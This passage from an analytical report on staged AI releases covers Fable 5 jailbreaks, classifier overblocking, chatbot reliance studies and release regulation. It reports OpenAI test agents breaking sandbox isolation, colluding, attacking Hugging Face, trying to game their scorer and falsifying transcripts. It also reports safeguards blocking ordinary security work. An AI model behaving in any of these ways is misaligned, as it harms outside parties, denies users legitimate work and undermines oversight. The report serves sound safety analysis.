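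Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's case in most detail. Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities for the Amazon researchers and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had received the sort of help ordinary defenders need. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

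The comparison with other models is good evidence that this output gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about the safeguards, because a small gap in them may lead to a larger one. The UK institute had gone from getting single answers to getting parts of longer attacks in about two days. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged the unprotected model too dangerous to release, so if people could easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 might carry the same risk.

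Anthropic replied that it had planned for small gaps. It set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin, and Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in this category. It also disputed a separate claim on similar grounds soon after launch. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company found some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general public information.

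Part of the disagreement was about what the trials were for and what counted as a failure, which a thousand more hours of bounty testing would not have settled. The bounty hunters tried to make a model carry out attacks, and Anthropic's main concern was a universal jailbreak, but the government acted on a much narrower finding. Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, that standard would stop nearly all new releases. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think is impossible.

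### The new classifier and its cost

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies to the attack that prompted the change and is little help in predicting what attackers will try next, much as the bank's 10% applied to borrowers who had not yet seen its new prices.

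The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. These can far outnumber the attacks it stops, because so few requests come from attackers. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are malicious. A classifier that blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest stops 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If the developer tightens it to block 99% and 2%, it stops four more attacks and about 10,000 more harmless requests. Tightening it may be worthwhile if each attack could shut down a hospital, but not if each would only reveal a flaw that free tools can find.

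Security workers had complained before the new classifier. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM as saying that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post remotely connected with security. Another researcher reported that merely asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. If people who defend software switch to a weaker tool as a result, the safeguards have changed the behaviour of users they were not aimed at.

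Anthropic later loosened the safeguards. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. With Fable 5.1, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now let people use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June was therefore allowed with Fable 5.1.

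### How ordinary users change

People who mean no harm change their behaviour too. Someone who begins by asking a chatbot for recipes may be giving it medical records a year later. With practice, people get better at getting what they want from the same model, and they find uses its developer never tested.

Users also learn to trust a model, which can cancel out an improvement in its accuracy. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 5% of its answers and users catch 80% of the mistakes, so 1% of answers mislead someone. The developer then cuts the error rate to 2%. In a short preview, users check as carefully as before, and only 0.4% of answers mislead them. After a few months of good answers, they catch just 30% of the mistakes, and 1.4% of answers mislead them. That is three and a half times the rate in the preview, and higher than the rate for the old, less accurate model.

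These numbers are invented. Measuring such changes in practice takes long studies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or anything the person liked). Participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

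People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started. But participants chose how long to talk, so the study can't show that the extra time was the cause. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more. Across all participants, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

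Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four weeks. This is weak evidence against growing reliance, since the researchers had asked for five minutes and most people roughly complied. The heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes. With light use, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. These advantages faded with heavy use, and people using the neutral voice did worse than text users on some measures. A developer that ran a short preview with light users could have concluded that voice was the safer product.

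In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned 183 people to either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups' social health did not differ significantly overall. The researchers also checked four weeks later who was still using the chatbot or the games. This follow-up comes closer to showing what people do when nobody is telling them to use a chatbot.

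These studies are careful but short and small compared with general use. Even if none of Fang and colleagues' 981 participants had come to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm would be 0.3%, or 3 million people on a service with a billion users.

### Streptomycin and the bacteria that survived it

Medicine has a closer parallel to this problem than the process industries do. In the late 1940s, Britain's Medical Research Council tested streptomycin, the first effective antibiotic for tuberculosis, in one of the first properly randomised clinical trials. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. After five years, 32 of the streptomycin patients (58%) and 35 of the bed-rest patients (67%) had died.

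The six-month result was correct. Streptomycin killed most of the bacteria, but a few were resistant and multiplied in patients who had seemed to be recovering. The researchers had early warning of this because they found resistant bacteria in many of the treated patients during the trial. They would have missed it if they had counted only deaths in the first six months.

Resistance also spreads from one patient to another, so a drug can fail in someone who has never taken it. The bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of penicillin-resistant infections among the staphylococcus infections she examined at a London hospital rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. A shared jailbreak similarly lets people defeat a safeguard they have never studied.

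Doctors restored much of streptomycin's effectiveness by giving it with a second drug, because few bacteria could survive both. AI developers layer their safeguards for the same reason. Both methods fail if a single change defeats every drug or every safeguard.

Antibiotic resistance is a poor guide to how quickly attackers and defenders will adapt. Bacteria become resistant through chance mutations and selection, while an attacker can study a safeguard and target its weak point. Defenders can also respond faster, since a new antibiotic takes years to develop and Anthropic had a new classifier in service less than three weeks after the government's order. The history of antibiotics gives a developer good reason to doubt that early results will last, but it can't show whether attackers or defenders will be ahead a year after a release.

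### Putting adaptation into the trial

Bacteria adapted after the doctors' trial had started, but AI developers can hire people to adapt their attacks before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier scheme that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. Paid attackers can try something else when a safeguard blocks them and learn from what almost worked. This answers much of the objection that a trial uses only past inputs.

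A developer would learn most by having testers attack the safeguards again after each fix. If testers need 20 hours to find the first bypass, 60 to find one after the first fix and 200 after the second, the safeguards are getting harder to bypass. If the figures are 20, 25 and 18, each fix is blocking only the attack already found. The tests of Fable 5 included one round of this kind. Trajectory Labs had developed a bypass against an earlier version of the safeguards, and the later changes slowed this skilled team but did not stop it. Anthropic reports that adapting the bypass to the launch version took five days.

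Such trials depend on who takes part. A criminal who could earn more from a jailbreak than the bounty pays has no reason to hand it in. The best official testers may not get access. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, which had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic did have outside organisations attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, and since July it has invited researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website for bug bounties. A permanent bounty lets testers keep adapting as long as attackers do, but once the model is released, testers are racing attackers to find jailbreaks.

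Paid testing is much less useful for predicting how ordinary users will change than for finding attacks, because a tester can't develop a year's worth of trust in a week. The nearest substitute is to keep following the people who got early access. If they started three months before everyone else, their habits may show what the public's will be like three months later. This works only if the early group resembles the public, so a group of 20 security-minded companies would not be suitable.

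### Gradual release as time to adjust

Gradual release also gives people time to adjust, which justifies it even if the developer learns little from each stage. Companies can repair software, schools can change how they set homework, and users can find out what a model is bad at before they depend on it. Perdomo and colleagues express this mathematically with a sensitivity condition, which limits how far the inputs can move for a given change in the model, so halving the change halves the maximum shift.

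A small change to a model can cause a sudden change in what attackers send it, because a safeguard may hold against everyone until somebody finds a gap and then fail for everyone who hears about it. A longer preview helps users learn the model's weaknesses only if they have access and use the extra time. Attackers who are not in the preview begin to respond only at general release, however long the preview lasted.

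Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 after July suggests a way round this. It gave everyone the model with very wide safeguards and narrowed them over the following months, so the permitted uses grew in stages instead of the number of users. The public, including attackers, had access at every stage, and Anthropic could see how people responded before it allowed more. But people with legitimate work in security and biology had to use a weaker model in the meantime. Moussouris's objection applies especially to them: defenders who can't use AI to find flaws will not be able to keep up with attackers who do.

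## Containing trials, undoing releases and repeating trials after changes

No trial can include everything people will do with a model once they have it, so some failures will come as a surprise. Their severity depends on how far the damage spreads before someone stops it and how much the developer can undo. Process engineers start with an advantage here over AI developers.

### Why a pilot plant is safer to fail in

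A pilot plant holds less material than a commercial plant, so it has less to burn, explode or leak. T2's 9,300-litre reactor exploded with the force of 640 kilograms of TNT. By proportion, an explosion in the chemist's one-litre glass reactor would have had the force of about 70 grams. That could have killed the chemist, but it would not have injured people in neighbouring businesses. For the same reason, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, applies its process safety rule to a hazardous chemical only when a process involves at least a threshold quantity of it.

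An AI model has its full abilities from the first test. The closest equivalent to testing in a smaller vessel is running fewer copies, but even one copy can do serious damage if it has a password and an internet connection. The harm in an AI trial therefore depends on what the copies can reach, what they can do there, whether they can work together and how soon someone stops them. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of all four in a single set of tests.

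### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a specified software flaw. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. It had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing such work, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

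METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers, reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They already had a way to get the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

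According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and some private data, and some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an earlier notice that the agents had used four accounts on four other outside services. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents returned to OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

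Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The run harmed another company even though it was the equivalent of a bench trial, the stage at which a failure should do the least harm.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began, and its staff made the connection the next day.

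There had been earlier signs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or did not act on. Agents had left one another messages during training as early as 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The security team closed the holes it knew about and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Savannah River's managers had likewise never heard about the six hours of off-scale benzene readings.

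OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. After studying the incident, it estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that estimate has the benefit of hindsight. A developer may have to remove a model's refusals to measure its hacking ability, but it does not have to leave the monitors off or let the model reach the internet.

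METR's account also has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so a developer can't assume that the record of a trial is accurate. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

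OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule that OpenAI's monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. This is a concrete stop criterion, which none of the release announcements from OpenAI or Anthropic contained. However, the rule depends on the monitors detecting the problem, and Fortune points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what it is doing.

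### Outsiders in a limited preview

A limited preview contains a model only if only the chosen users can reach it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, and had used it regularly since. The report relied on one unnamed person and documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, and that the group had reportedly not used the model for hacking.

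According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating. A spokesperson quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* said the access had stayed within the contractor's environment and had not affected Anthropic's systems. Nobody reported that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

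David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each of 2,000 people had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. Lindner also thought China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the forum group's success.

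Bloomberg's report came two weeks after the announcement. A developer that counts only its approved users would have missed this group and learned nothing from how the group used the model. Adding partners to a preview increases variety but also gives outsiders more ways to gain access.

### What a developer can undo

A company that hosts its own model can replace it quickly, because every request goes through its servers. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's demand. But the GPT-4o update had been in use for up to four days before OpenAI began to reverse it. For planning purposes, the time to undo a release runs from the first failure and includes the time people take to notice the problem and agree on a response.

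To be able to roll back a release, the developer also has to keep the old model, its instructions and its safeguards in working order, and have enough computers to run them for all users. By then, other companies may have built products that depend on the new model, which a rollback could disrupt.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, where it could filter requests, suspend users and update the safeguards. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence and a filter for sexual images, but users could switch the filter off, and the company had no practical way to enforce the licence. People soon adapted the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues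 found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 for this on a large scale.

Taking down copies later is only a partial remedy, because people modify models and upload them again. One website archives models from Civitai, a popular model-sharing site, so that they stay available after Civitai removes them. Kamachee and colleagues hold both developers and distribution sites responsible. Developers can remove sexual images from the training data before publication, and sites can take down models designed for abuse. Neither step will stop everyone, but Kamachee and colleagues argue that making misuse harder still reduces it. A developer that means to publish weights has to use the last trial before publication to catch problems that a rollback could otherwise correct.

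Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI could lock away its research model but could not make Hugging Face's private data secret again. Withdrawal also cannot delete a weapon recipe that someone has saved, fix a flaw in code that a company has installed, or recover money that an agent has sent to a thief. Developers can limit such harm by requiring a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, at least during the trial.

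### When a change reopens the safety review

Plants change after they start up, and an old safety review may not cover the new arrangement. OSHA therefore requires employers to have written procedures for *management of change*. Before anyone changes the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures of a covered process, the employer must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new instructions workers will need, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train affected workers before the process restarts.

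If the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, the employer must also carry out a *pre-startup safety review*. Before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process, the review confirms that the equipment matches its design, that emergency and operating procedures are adequate, and that the workers are trained. At a plant with such procedures, someone would have had to justify an increase like T2's, which made batches a third larger from Batch 42 onward. The rule does not require a new pilot run, but the review may show that the plant needs one.

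OSHA exempts "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. A replacement in kind is harder to define for an AI system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the model as one part of an AI agent, along with its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and safeguards. A developer can change any of the other parts without changing the model's weights. Memory can change even if the developer does nothing, because some agents store what they learn from each task.

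Such changes can matter as much as new weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack the computers around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is OpenAI's own test of one kind of misbehaviour, but it suggests that a developer could make a well-tested model far more dangerous by changing only the instructions and software around it. Even the software that generates replies can matter, since a difference there probably caused the worst error in OpenAI's deployment simulations.

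A cautious developer would therefore treat a change as a replacement in kind only if it is a move to identical servers running identical software, and would still run a short comparison to check.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. The developer itself decides, in its published safety framework, how much modification is substantial, and the law does not require a trial of the changed model.

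Under SB 53, making a model available mainly for third-party evaluation does not count as deployment. A preview for outside testers might therefore not require the report, but a preview for paying customers probably would.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its own developer can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Mythos access, as reported,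 meets none of these conditions, and it is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in meets any.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate defines catastrophic risk in much the same way as California's law. The Act also requires a public report for a new or substantially modified model, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The main difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

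The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to describing a staged release. It suggests giving access to vetted users first and expanding it as evidence from monitoring comes in. Signatories must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which is close to a written stop criterion. If the risks become unacceptable, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment. Once weights are published, a recall can only stop further official downloads.

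The code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Act's rules for such models are enforceable from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadlines for incidents.

| Rule | After a significant change | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
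| OSHA process safety rule | Review before restarting | Start investigating within 48 hours |
| California SB 53 | New public report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | New public report | Report within 72 hours, with a separate rule for imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | Keep the model's safety report up to date | Report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

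The deadlines for AI incidents would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after its alarm went off, but agents had been using the internet without permission since May. OSHA's rule is stricter because it also covers near misses, meaning incidents that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to start investigating within 48 hours of the late-May sighting, about six weeks before the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

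### A release schedule with numbers

A developer can combine these ideas by tying each increase in access to the evidence so far and to how quickly it can undo a mistake. Suppose a chatbot will handle 140 million conversations a day after general release. Its developer decides that a bad release should cause no more than 10 dangerous answers before the developer can restore the old model. It allows one day to notice the problem and another to switch back.

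By the zero-failure bound, *n* clean conversations limit the rate of dangerous answers to about 3/*n*. If the next stage has *c* conversations a day and the developer needs *t* days to reverse it, the expected number of dangerous answers is at most 3*ct*/*n*. To keep this below a limit *H*, the developer needs

*c* ≤ *Hn* / (3*t*)

With *H* = 10 and *t* = 2, the next stage can have up to 1.67 conversations a day for every clean conversation so far. The developer also sets a minimum of two weeks per stage.

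| Stage | Conversations a day | Minimum time | Total clean conversations by the end | Daily limit for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | 30,000 | 14 days | 420,000 | 700,000 |
| 0.5% of traffic | 700,000 | 14 days | 10.2 million | 17 million |
| 10% of traffic | 14 million | 14 days | 206 million | 344 million |
| General release | 140 million | | | |

The model reaches everyone after six weeks. If the developer needed five days to notice and reverse a bad release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the same formula would limit the second stage to 280,000 conversations a day and the third to 2.9 million. The developer would then need a fourth stage at about 30 million, extending the schedule to eight weeks. A faster rollback saves two weeks here, which gives the developer a commercial reason to practise rollbacks.

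Before the first stage, the developer should write down terms such as these:

- **Going on.** The stage has lasted its minimum time, the count of clean conversations is complete, and hired attackers have spent the agreed number of hours on the current safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.
- **Stopping.** Staff pause the new model if they can't dismiss an alert about a dangerous answer within 30 minutes, or if the monitors have been down for an hour.
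- **Rollback.** Before each increase, staff move everyone at the current stage back to the old model as a drill. If this takes more than a day, they fix the problem before expanding.
- **Incidents.** Staff start investigating within 48 hours, near misses included, and inform regulators and affected companies within 72.
- **Changes.** New weights restart the trial from the limited preview. A new tool, instruction or looser safeguard resets the count for every conversation it could affect.

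The last item needs an exception for emergencies. If attackers are using a jailbreak, the developer can't wait two weeks to block it. It could install a tighter filter immediately, set an expiry date for it, and test it properly before then.

If the checker catches only half of the dangerous answers, the developer should halve each daily limit. The minimum times also give less assurance than readers might infer from the conversation counts. If failures cluster in bad weeks, six weeks without a failure are still consistent with up to 39% of weeks being bad, and slow harms may not appear at all.

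Requiring a trial with no dangerous answers can also block a good model. Suppose the true rate is one dangerous answer in 100 million conversations. After general release, the model would give about three in two days, well within the limit of 10. But it has only a 13% chance of completing all 206 million trial conversations without one. The developer could allow up to two dangerous answers in the 10% stage, because the upper bound for general release would still be about 8.6 in two days. That raises the model's chance of passing to about 62%. Staff should still pause to investigate each dangerous answer, and if the investigation leads to a material change, the count starts again.

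### Delay, unequal access and competition

A developer that made a material change every month would never finish a six-week trial, and one that ran full trials one after another could complete only eight a year. It would have to group its changes into fewer releases, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that its pause and new controls after July brought significant cost and delay to its research.

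Delaying a release can reduce safety as well as cost money. If the old model gives 3,000 dangerous answers a week and the new one would give 300, six weeks of staging means 16,200 extra dangerous answers. The schedule should therefore be shorter when a release is mainly meant to fix a known fault. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

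Staged access also favours whoever gets it first. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the break-in by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender". Lindner worries that smaller companies may struggle to keep up with attackers who use AI. A developer could reserve some preview places for hospitals, small firms and volunteers who maintain open-source software. This would also make the preview's users more like the public, although each new organisation would be another possible source of leaks.

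Competition pressures developers to relax every number in the schedule. A rival that skips the trial can win customers for six weeks, and a developer losing them will be tempted to shorten the stages or decide that a change was not material. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to match the hacking abilities of its July agents soon. Once people can download a model with the same abilities, holding back a hosted one prevents much less harm. Common minimum terms would reduce the pressure, but California's law lets each developer define even what counts as a substantial modification.

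A company that invites outsiders to investigate and report on an incident risks embarrassment that a more secretive rival avoids. METR's researchers admit that they kept this in mind while drafting and editing their report, since a harsh one might discourage other developers from letting them in, but they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to allow such investigations would remove some of that pressure, because developers could no longer refuse them.
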